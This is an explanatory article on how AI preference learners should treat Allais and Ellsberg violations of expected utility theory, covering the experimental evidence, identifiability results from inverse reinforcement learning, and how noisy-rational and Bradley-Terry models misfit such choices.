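# Should AI systems that learn human preferences correct choices that break expected utility theory?

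## Allais and Ellsberg choices, and what a preference learner does with them

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice when outcomes are uncertain. Under this theory, a rational person gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the largest total. Economists and statisticians have defended the theory as a norm since the 1940s, and have known for almost as long that people depart from it, sometimes in consistent patterns. The two best-known patterns come from choice problems devised by the French economist Maurice Allais and the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg.

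A preference learner is an AI system that infers what a person wants from choices, comparisons or other behaviour, and then acts or advises on it. When it finds an Allais or Ellsberg pattern in someone's choices, it can treat the pattern as an error and remove it, treat it as part of what the person values and respect it, or leave the matter open. Which of these is right depends on a dispute about rationality that began in 1952 and is still unsettled.

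### Lotteries, utility and the axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. Its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. For example, a coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 u($100) + 0.5 u($0), where u stands for utility. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we can set u($0) to 0.

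The justification for the expected utility formula comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first proved in the 1947 edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and that others soon restated in simpler forms. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) gives a version with three axioms. The first is ordering: a person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second, continuity, means roughly that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability cannot offset it. The third, independence, is the one that matters here. If a person prefers A to B, then mixing each with the same third lottery C in the same proportion must not change that preference. In symbols, for any α strictly between 0 and 1, A is better than B exactly when αA + (1−α)C is better than αB +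 (1−α)C.

People choose as if they were maximising expected utility if and only if their preferences satisfy all three axioms. So if someone's preferences violate independence, no utility function fits them.

The statistician Leonard Savage used a counterpart of independence, the sure-thing principle, for choices where the probabilities are not given. Under this principle, events in which two options have the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. Mongin warns that the two principles are not mathematically equivalent, although the early debaters, including Allais and Savage, often treated them as the same.

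### The Allais problem

Allais published his problem in 1953 with prizes of 100 and 500 million francs. The dollar version has the same probabilities and consists of two separate choices, between 1A and 1B and between 2A and 2B.

| Option | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1B | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 2A | 11% | 0 | 89% |
| 2B | 0 | 10% | 90% |

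Many people choose 1A and 2B, a combination known as the Allais pattern. Option 1A is appealing because it guarantees a fortune, while 1B carries a small chance of winning nothing. In the other pair, the person will probably win nothing either way, the 11% and 10% chances of winning look much the same, and the prize in 2B is five times as large.

No expected utility function allows this combination. With u($0) set to 0, preferring 1A to 1B means

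u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m),

and subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m).

Preferring 2A to 2B means 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m), which is the same inequality. So an expected utility maximizer who chooses 1A also chooses 2A, and one who chooses 1B also chooses 2B, unless they are exactly indifferent in both pairs. If u($1m) is set to 1, a person who takes 1A and 2B puts u($5m) below 1.1 with the first choice and above 1.1 with the second.

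The conflict can be traced to independence using a gamble G that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11% chance of playing G amounts to a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option 1A then offers an 11% chance of $1 million, and option 1B an 11% chance of G, with the remaining 89% paying $1 million in both. Options 2A and 2B are the same except that the remaining 89% pays nothing. Under independence, changing this shared part should not affect whether someone prefers $1 million or G. This argument assumes that people treat a two-stage lottery exactly like a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Mongin points out that experiments on the problem cannot by themselves distinguish a violation of independence from a violation of that assumption.

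### How common and how fragile the pattern is

Allais included the problem in a 1952 questionnaire, and 46% of the answers he analysed violated expected utility. In the studies that established it as an experimental subject between 1968 and 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the highest violation rate, 61%, while the other rates ranged from 27% to 42%. Mongin judged that Kahneman and Tversky had calibrated their numbers artfully.

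Results varied far more in later experiments. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the Allais pattern is "a fragile empirical finding". One of these experiments, which John Conlisk ran in 1989, used the probabilities and imaginary millions in the table above. Of 236 people, 43.6% chose 1A with 2B, 6.8% made the opposite violation (1B with 2A), and about half were consistent. When Conlisk presented the same problem to 212 others with the lotteries broken into steps, the Allais pattern fell to 10.8% and the opposite violation rose to 17.0%. In a representative sample of the Dutch population, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller found the pattern in 33.9% of people facing imaginary millions and 18.5% of those playing for real prizes of at most about $28. Among students in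 their laboratory who played for the small real prizes, it was 6.8%.

The opposite violation tends to be more common than the Allais pattern when experimenters split the risk evenly between the best and worst outcomes, instead of ten to one as Allais did. In one such experiment, 56.2% of people made the opposite violation and 3.2% showed the Allais pattern. Across the whole collection, the Allais pattern was about three times as frequent as its opposite when the stakes were imaginary, and slightly less frequent than its opposite when they were real.

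Allais's own numbers are thus close to the conditions that produce the pattern: enormous imaginary prizes, bare probabilities and a lopsided split. Someone who violates expected utility theory on them may well follow it on a $20 bet. A learner still can't ignore the pattern, because larger payoffs make it more frequent with real money too, and people might most want advice when the stakes are large.

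Some of the violations may also be noise, since people often choose differently when they meet the same problem twice. Economists are debating whether noise explains the common ratio effect, a relative of the Allais problem in which people take a sure payment over a larger risky one but switch when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Christina McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that noise can produce the switch in someone whose underlying preferences fit expected utility, and they found no systematic effect when they asked people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, replied that the valuation tests are biased. They count a preference only where more than half of the choices go one way, and by that standard 41% of 143 earlier studies show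 the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the same test gives 10% for the effect and 10% for its reverse, so here too the result depends heavily on which numbers the experimenter picks.

### Ellsberg's urn

In Ellsberg's 1961 problem, unlike the Allais problem, some of the probabilities are unknown. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person makes two choices about a ball drawn from the urn. The first is between winning $100 if the ball is red and winning $100 if it is black. The second is between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

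Many people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second, taking the known odds each time (30 balls in 90, then 60 in 90). No single set of probabilities can explain this Ellsberg pattern. Betting on red over black implies that red is more probable than black. Betting on black or yellow over red or yellow implies that black is more probable than red, since yellow is included in both bets. The pattern also breaks the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each choice pay the same if yellow is drawn.

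Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose probabilities are unknown, would explain the choices, but Savage's axioms don't allow it. Pawitan and Lee (2021) make the general point in *On rereading Savage* that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat all uncertainties like ordinary probability, whether they concern a fair coin or an election. The urn adds a difficulty for a system that infers values from behaviour, because the contradiction is in the probability of black rather than, as in the Allais problem, the utility of $5 million. The learner therefore has to decide whether it has misread the person's beliefs or the person dislikes ambiguity.

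### The dispute between Allais and Savage

Allais and Savage met in May 1952 at a conference on risk in Paris, where Savage presented the axioms of his theory. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Allais asked Savage during a lunch break to choose a gamble from each of two pairs, and that Savage's choices violated one of his own axioms. Mongin notes that the conference proceedings do not mention the problem, and historians have had to reconstruct when it began to circulate.

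Savage gave his considered reply in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he imagined a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With his prizes doubled to match those used here, the tickets pay as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
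| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so Savage set those tickets aside. Both pairs then reduce to the same choice between $1 million on eleven tickets and $5 million on ten of them. When he looked at it this way, he preferred the $1 million. He kept 1A, switched from 2B to 2A, and wrote that he had "corrected an error", while admitting that his first answers still attracted him. In the same passage, which The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) reproduces at more length, he conceded that in one important sense preferences are subjective and cannot be in error, but he thought there was a subtler sense in which they can.

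The economist Ole Hagen pointed out a gap in this argument in 1972. The original problem doesn't specify which tickets win. Moving 2B's ten winning tickets from 2–11 to 91–100 leaves every probability unchanged, but removing the shared tickets then no longer reduces both problems to the same choice. A defender of Savage can answer that if only probabilities matter, every layout is equally good, so we may as well use the convenient one. But that answer relies on the same assumption about equivalent lotteries that was already needed to get from Allais's problem to independence.

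Allais thought it could be rational to choose both 1A and 2B. In Mongin's reading of the record, hardly anyone in Paris defended expected utility as a description of real people, and the dispute was over whether a rational person should follow it. Allais thought a very prudent person could reasonably give weight to certainty when it is available and take more risk when it isn't. He also denied that the parts of a lottery can be valued separately. In his view, the value of eleven tickets that pay $1 million each depends on whether the other 89 also pay $1 million, as in 1A, or pay nothing, as in 2A.

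### What a preference learner takes in, assumes and puts out

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference. *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (Naudé, 2023) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Paul Samuelson. A preference learner automates the inference. Its input may be a person's answers to paired questions like Allais's, their purchases, or the films they watched to the end. From this it estimates what the person wants, often as a utility function or what AI researchers call a reward function, and uses the estimate to recommend something or to act.

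To infer values from choices, a preference learner uses a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's values produce choices, including any errors. The learner works backwards from the observed choices, looking for values that would make them likely under the model. This assumption measurably affects even everyday systems. Naudé describes recommender systems, which suggest films or products, that made better predictions when researchers built in the kind of utility function economists use, allowing for goods that complement or replace each other.

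Suppose a user has chosen 1A and 2B. If the learner assumes that people always take the option with the higher expected utility, no utility function fits, since u($5m) would have to be both below and above 1.1. Under a noisy-rational model, in which people choose better options more often and all departures are random, the learner can keep expected utility and attribute the conflict to chance. A third model adds probability weighting, a function that turns stated probabilities into the weights a person's choices imply. This model can fit both choices without treating either as a mistake. Even a perfect fit would not settle whether the learner should remove the weights as a distortion or keep them as part of the person's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends keeping them in some cases. Under her risk-weighted expected utility theory, a rational person may give worse or better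 outcomes more weight than their probabilities.

Naudé reports that the economist Ken Binmore suggested dealing with Ellsberg's problem by first screening out agents who fail some other test of rationality, and adds that people who build AI agents do this implicitly, because the agents they select are not human. A preference learner may itself be such an agent, but it cannot use this approach on its user, because it has to learn that person's preferences and not those of someone more consistent.

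### Correct, respect or stay uncertain

Suppose the system now chooses for the user in both pairs, with real prizes. A learner that respects the pattern picks 1A and 2B, as the user did. A learner that corrects it must change one of the two choices. If it follows Savage, it picks 1A and 2A, and the user gives up a 10% chance of $5 million for an 11% chance of $1 million, which lowers their expected winnings by $390,000. If it changes the first choice instead, it picks 1B and 2B, and the user now has a 1% chance of winning nothing in pair 1, a risk they had turned down.

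How much the user loses from an uncorrected mistake depends on which choice was mistaken. Suppose that Savage's correction is right and the user's true utilities favour 1A and 2A. Then u($5m) is below 1.1 and, if more money is better, above 1. If the system leaves 2B in place, the user loses 0.11 − 0.10 u($5m), which is less than the value of a 1% chance of $1 million. Suppose instead that the true utilities favour 1B and 2B. If the system leaves 1A in place, the user loses 0.10 u($5m) − 0.11, and this loss has no such limit because u($5m) may be far above 1.1. Both calculations assume expected utility theory. If Allais was right about this user, the correction does the harm, and these formulas can't be used to calculate how much.

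A learner that stays uncertain considers several of these possibilities when choosing what to do next. If it has narrowed them down to Savage's correction and the user's own pattern, both lead to 1A, so it can act in pair 1 at once and needs help only with pair 2. It might ask the user about pair 2, or show the ticket table and ask again, although experiments in which people see their choices conflict with an axiom have had mixed results.

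The learners also differ on the urn. Suppose a winning bet pays $101 on black and $100 on red. A correcting learner that has no reason to expect black more or less than yellow gives black a probability of one third, the same as red, and bets on black for the extra dollar. A learner that respects ambiguity aversion bets on red if the user would give up a dollar for known odds. An uncertain learner would first try to find out whether the user had avoided black because they were suspicious of how someone filled the urn.

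## Why choices alone do not show which violations are errors

An AI system cannot work out what a person wants just by watching their choices for longer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that even a full account of what the person would do in every possible situation is not enough without an assumption about how rational they are. The result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research concerned with inferring goals from behaviour.

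### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what the person does in each situation. All of the person's skill, bias and carelessness is in the planner. An observer sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner produces exactly the observed behaviour when given that reward function.

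Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They treat this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is do not imply conclusions about what ought to be.

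The possible harm is large. Regret is how much less a policy earns than the best policy would under the true reward function. Using a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, the paper shows that for any policy an AI system follows, there is a reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which the policy's regret is at least half the worst possible.

Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward changes no decision, so ambiguity about the scale of rewards is harmless. Others disappear when the learner watches someone act well in enough different environments. But the ambiguity between planner and reward remains however many environments the learner observes, because the learner has no prior assumptions about which planners are plausible. More data wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour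 and surroundings.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found three absurd pairs whose complexity is always close to the minimum. In the first, the user who picked 1A and 2B wants nothing and picks these options out of fixed habit. In the second, the user wants only to pick 1A and 2B, and does so perfectly. In the third, the user wants above all to avoid these options and reliably does the opposite of what they want.

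The three absurd pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest program that encodes a compatible pair. Running that program produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three. Each absurd pair therefore needs a program at most slightly longer than the shortest one. This assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which those extra lines are few. There is no agreed definition of "reasonable", and in a contrived language the sensible explanation could have the shortest code. The paper also sketches an argument that penalising slow programs would not help.

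We can also reverse the sign of every reward in a sensible pair and replace the planner with one that does the opposite of what the original would do with the reversed rewards. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer, but under the new pair the person wants the opposite of everything they wanted under the original.

These proofs show that the absurd pairs are near the minimum, but it is only a conjecture that the sensible pair is far from it. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by arguing that a sensible pair contains a great deal of information about bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate and how much it changes what they will pay for wine. They also argue that judgements of rationality add information that isn't in the behaviour, since people disagree about them. They cite a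 1974 study of the Allais problem by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational.

A good objection to the conjecture is that a sensible pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If people do choose by consulting their wants and processing them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain just those wants and that imperfect process. The absurd pairs have to be built from the behaviour, so they would then be slightly longer. Similarly, physicists still rely on simplicity even though one can invent absurd laws that merely list everything that happens.

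The comparison with physics is limited because a system that only had to predict the user could ignore the split between planner and reward, while a preference learner has to serve the reward and correct for the planner. The objection leaves the conjecture unproven. But if the sensible pair is simpler than its sign-reversed twin, its description may be only a few symbols shorter, in a language that somebody had to choose. That is a weak basis for deciding what a person wants.

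### Three readings of one Allais pattern

The same ambiguity arises between explanations of the Allais pattern that reasonable people hold. It is not limited to theories nobody would build an adviser on, such as the theory that its user wants nothing. We can see this in the user who chose 1A and 2B, setting u($0) to 0 and u($1m) to 1.

On the risk-attitude reading, u($5m) is 2 and the user values lotteries by risk-weighted expected utility. This calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement in utility, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Option 1B offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, just below 1A's value of 1. Option 2A has a value of 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and 2B has a value of 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so the user was right to choose 1A and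 2B.

The distortion reading assumes the same utilities and the same squaring of probabilities, but treats the squaring as an error in how the user applies expected utility. Without the squaring, 1B is worth 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.09, which is more than 1A, and 2B is worth 0.20, which is more than 2A at 0.11. The user should have chosen 1B and 2B, so choosing 1A was the mistake.

On the rounding reading, u($5m) is only 1.05, and the user follows expected utility except that they treat chances of 10% and 11% as equal. Rounding doesn't affect the first pair, where the user compares a certainty with a gamble. They were right to choose 1A, which is worth 1, because 1B is worth 0.89 + 0.10 × 1.05 = 0.995. In the second pair, rounding leads them to choose 2B for its larger prize, which is a mistake because 2B is worth 0.105 and 2A is worth 0.11.

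| Reading | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude | 1 | 0.9901 | 0.0121 | 0.02 | 1A and 2B |
| Distortion | 1 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1B and 2B |
| Rounding | 1 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.105 | 1A and 2A |

A designer who treats every violation of the independence axiom as an error has ruled out only the risk-attitude reading. The designer must still decide whether the violation came from distortion or rounding, and this determines which choice to correct, because the two readings support opposite options in both pairs. Savage corrected his own choices by keeping 1A and switching to 2A, which fits the rounding reading but would be wrong for a user whose violation came from distortion.

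Asking more questions can help distinguish some of these readings. If the user is offered a choice between $1 million for certain and an 80% chance of $5 million, someone who squares probabilities values the gamble at 0.80² × 2 = 1.28 and takes it. Someone with the utilities from the rounding reading values it at 0.84 and refuses. This extra choice separates rounding from the other two readings, as long as the designer has excluded stranger errors. Without that restriction, by the theorem, some planner would produce the same choices from a u($5m) of 1.05.

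A user's choices between lotteries cannot show whether squaring probabilities is a risk attitude or a distortion, because both explanations use the same formula to predict every choice. They lead to different actions only when the system chooses for the user. Suppose the options are a certain $1 million, which the user values at 1, and a 60% chance of $5 million, which the user values at 2. The user would keep the certain million, because 0.60² × 2 is 0.72, which is less than 1. A learner that treats the squaring as a distortion would take the gamble for the user, because 0.60 × 2 is 1.20. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because moving one short formula from the reward to the planner barely changes the length of a program.

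### What goes wrong when the human model is wrong

Working systems avoid the problem by assuming a model of how people choose, such as the noisy-rational one, but that model may be false. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart under the field's standard human models, and how far real behaviour can depart from each model before it leads to faulty conclusions. They note that most work in the field assumes people are risk-neutral, and cite Allais and Ellsberg as evidence that people often are not. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), they extended the analysis to another common mismatch, people who discount the future hyperbolically instead of at a constant rate.

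Skalse and Abate expect every human model to be wrong somewhere, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2022 paper in which Skalse and Abate found that a wrong model almost always yields a wrong reward function. According to the same summary, the noisy-rational model leads to the right policy in the long run only if people take the best action more often than any other. Under the distortion reading, this condition fails because the user tends to take 1A when 1B is better. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions are continuous, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

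That last result describes what can happen in bad cases. In 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, which Skalse and Abate also discuss, wrong models caused large errors, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. So it is worth building better psychology into a learner, although the learner still could not use it to determine whether an accurately described pattern is a mistake.

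### Assumptions that restore identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if perfect data of a given kind would determine it. Several recent papers prove that something a preference learner needs is not identifiable from choices, then add an assumption or a measurement that makes it identifiable.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studied the pairwise comparisons that developers use to train AI systems on human feedback. In his model, the log-odds that a person picks one option over another equal the difference in value times the attention the person gives to that comparison, plus a default tendency. If attention is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, choice frequencies reveal the values up to scale. If attention and defaults can both vary freely, any set of values fits any set of frequencies. An even split may then mean that two options are nearly equal,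 or that people fail to notice how they differ, as the user overlooks one percentage point on the rounding reading.

More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Xing gives an example with three items whose true values are 2, 1 and 0, where most people choose the better item in every pair. The standard statistical model still ranks the middle item first, because people attend far more closely to the difference between the lower two.

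The sign reversal in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also appears in practical work. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each expert who labels data a trust score, which is negative if the expert systematically prefers the worse option. Reversing all the scores along with the reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so the method relies on most experts being reliable. That may be reasonable for experts judging a robot's movements, but it would be a poor rule for the Allais problem, because how often people show the pattern varies so much with the prizes that a majority could endorse it in one experiment and reject it in another.

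Other methods add information about each option by itself. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the value of an AI system's response as having both an average and a spread. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, but the learner can identify them if it also has the probabilities that each response exceeds two fixed levels of value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. If the preference learner knows only that the person's regret approaches zero over time, it can find their preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. If the person's behaviour settles into the noisy-rational pattern, the preference learner can use their occasional inferior choices to infer that ranking and estimate the whole reward function.

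Economists face a version of the problem that also includes beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone is not enough to determine a person's rewards, their beliefs about what will happen and how much they discount the future together. Researchers can sometimes infer the beliefs by treating the rewards as known, for instance by assuming that a player who serves in a game cares only about winning it. If a learner assumed that a user betting on Ellsberg's urn wants the $100 and has no feelings about unknown odds, it could infer what they believe about the black balls, but it would have to interpret any dislike of ambiguity as a strange belief.

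Schwarzer and colleagues collect behaviour from tasks where the true rewards are already known, then train a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. With enough data, the method infers rewards as accurately as the behaviour allows, even when people act badly, provided they behave the same way during training and use. It suits a robot learning which object someone wants moved, because researchers can assign the goal in advance. In the Allais problem, researchers can set the prizes but not the correct attitude to risk. Someone would have to label 1A or 2B as a mistake before training, and the system would learn that person's judgement.

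Armstrong and Mindermann call such verdicts normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them. They think people share many of these assumptions, since we judge each other's wants and errors all the time and often agree. A designer could assume, for example, that expected utility is the standard and that people depart from it in only a few known ways, and then infer the errors and the preferences together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautiously concludes that systems trained on comparisons can behave usefully even though the reward they learn does not measure welfare without further interpretation.

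### Evidence from outside the choices

Response times can provide evidence about preferences that choices alone do not. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, showed that inferring preferences from noisy choices normally requires assumptions about the noise, and that a simple condition on response times can replace those assumptions. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that predicting choices between new pairs of options still requires some assumptions about noise. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that systems can record response times without disturbing the user.

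Xing found that response times carried some information about the size of a difference, while a single choice carried almost none. The analysis covered 31,854 comparisons in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. This was a test of perception, so the result may not apply to choices about values. If it does, response times could help show whether the user who took 2B was choosing between options they valued almost equally. They would not show whether the choice reflected an attitude to risk or a distortion, because the user applies the same formula under both interpretations.

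Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that examining how a person reaches a decision might help. In their example, Alice calls in a poker game. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. Someone who could observe her decision process could tell which explanation was right if they knew what each part of the process represented.

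With people, the nearest substitute is to ask them why they chose as they did. A user who says 10% and 11% are practically the same gives evidence for rounding. Saying they could not bear to lose a certain million would support either of the other readings. The system could also ask how often 2B would pay out in a hundred tries. If the user answers ten, they have understood the odds, which rules out a simple misperception but not a mistake in weighing them. Stated reasons are behaviour too, so the system can use them only by assuming that the user is sincere and has some insight into their own thinking.

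Asking the user to reconsider raises the same difficulty. Suppose the user looks at the ticket table and chooses again. Switching to 2A would suggest rounding, switching to 1B would suggest distortion, and keeping both choices would suggest a settled attitude to risk. Each inference depends on the later choice reflecting the user's values better than the earlier one. Slovic and Tversky found that some of their participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A learner that relies on reconsidered choices therefore also has to decide which arguments the user should hear before choosing again.

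## Treating violations as random error

Most preference learners in use assume that people tend to choose what is better for them and that any departures are random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version of this noisy-rational model, Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a formula in statistical mechanics. The probability of a choice c is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility (EU):

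P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β rises the best option comes closer and closer to certain. With only two options, the formula becomes

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βD)),

where D is the expected utility of the risky option minus that of the safe one. For example, if u($5m) is 1.05 on the scale used earlier, D in the first Allais pair is −0.005. The model predicts that someone with these utilities takes the risky 1B 38% of the time if β is 100, and less than 1% of the time if β is 1,000.

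Developers of language models use nearly the same formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. People compare two responses from a language model and say which is better. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score r and predicts that people prefer the first with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Developers find the scores that best fit many such comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The formula omits β because doubling it would have the same effect as doubling every score.

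Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain where the formula comes from. Suppose a person's utility for each option shifts by a random amount every time they choose, and they take whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The result is the probit model if the shifts follow a bell curve, and Bradley-Terry if they follow the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided.

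### Fitting the Allais choices

In both Allais pairs, the two options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which cancels out and leaves D = 0.10 u($5m) − 0.11. The model therefore predicts the same proportion of risky choices in both pairs, whatever the values of u($5m) and β.

Suppose 80% of a large group choose 1A and 80% choose 2B. The risky option then gets 20% of the choices in the first pair and 80% in the second, but the model assigns it the same probability in both. The best fit is the average, 50%, and the formula gives 50% only when βD is zero. Either u($5m) is exactly 1.1 and everyone is indifferent in both pairs, or β is 0 and everyone is choosing at random. Yet at least 60% of the group must have chosen both 1A and 2B, and only 25% would have done so if they were choosing at random.

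Real data can look much like this. *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024) cites a version of the problem by Kahneman and Tversky. When people chose between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400, 83% chose the $2,500 gamble. When both options also included a 66% chance of $2,400, which made the second option certain, only 18% chose the gamble. The noisy-rational model would again predict that about half would choose it in each case.

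Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help. The probit model also depends only on D, so it predicts equal shares. If the noise is larger in one pair than in the other, the shares can differ, but both stay on the same side of 50%. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a model in which people cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close. In the Allais problem the utility gap is the same size in both pairs, so under this model people would notice it in both or in neither.

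Random error also fails to explain John Conlisk's results if people differ from each other. Suppose each person has their own probability p of taking the risky option, and their errors in the two pairs are independent. Each person then has a p(1 − p) chance of choosing 1A and 2B, and the same chance of choosing 1B and 2A. The two violations should therefore be equally common, and neither should exceed 25%. In Conlisk's experiment, the Allais pattern was well above 25% and about six times as common as its opposite. Random error better explains experiments with real money, where the two violations are about equally common overall.

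Noise can explain more of the common ratio effect, because D shrinks along with the chances of winning. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 20% of people preferred an 80% chance of $4,000 to a certain $3,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65% preferred the $4,000 gamble. Dividing D by four raises the model's prediction from 20% to 41%, so noise accounts for part of the change, but shrinking D cannot raise the prediction above 50%.

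### What the learner would recommend

A learner that settles on u($5m) = 1.1 has no reason to recommend either option in either Allais pair. If someone added a dollar to each prize in 1B, the learner would recommend 1B to the whole group, although 80% had turned it down. A learner that settles on β = 0 would give the same advice as if it had never seen the choices. The same thing happens with a single user who chose 1A and 2B once each, since (1 − p)p is also highest when p is 50%.

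The mistake carries over to other decisions. Suppose everyone in a group fits the risk-attitude reading, squaring probabilities and valuing $5 million at 2, and their choices are noisy, with β at 150. About 82% will choose 1A and 77% will choose 2B. A learner that has the correct β but assumes expected utility will infer that u($5m) is about 1.09, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident. If it has to choose between a certain $1 million and an 80% chance of $5 million, it will value the gamble at 0.87 and choose the million, even though the people it is choosing for value the gamble at 1.28.

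A designer could easily detect the bad fit by comparing the model with one that allows a different share in each pair. If 100 people split 80/20 on one pair and 20/80 on the other, their choices are more than 10¹⁶ times as probable under the second model. But a designer who looks only at the fitted utilities would miss the problem, because they look ordinary. Fixing the model means either changing the formula for value, as training objectives based on prospect theory do, or putting the noise in how people perceive the probabilities instead of in the final comparison.

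### How much a wrong human model distorts the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error in the human model can ruin the inferred reward, but they consider this unlikely in practice. Their proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the learner's data.

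They also proved a more reassuring result, which assumes that choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the gap between how people behave and how the human model predicts they behave, so improving the model lowers the limit on the error.

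Hong and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes and in a game where players land a spacecraft and the learner must infer where the landing pad is. One test used data from ten real players, who often misjudged gravity and crashed. As the researchers gradually changed the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play to the way these players actually behaved, the error in the inferred location shrank.

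This is good evidence that small errors in the human model are usually tolerable, but the error in the Allais case is large. If u($5m) is 2 and β is 150, the noisy-rational model with expected utility gives 1A a probability of about 1 in 730,000, but 82% of the group in the example choose it. With a gap that size, the bound allows a large error in the inferred utility. The landing game is also an easier case because everyone agrees that crashing is a mistake.

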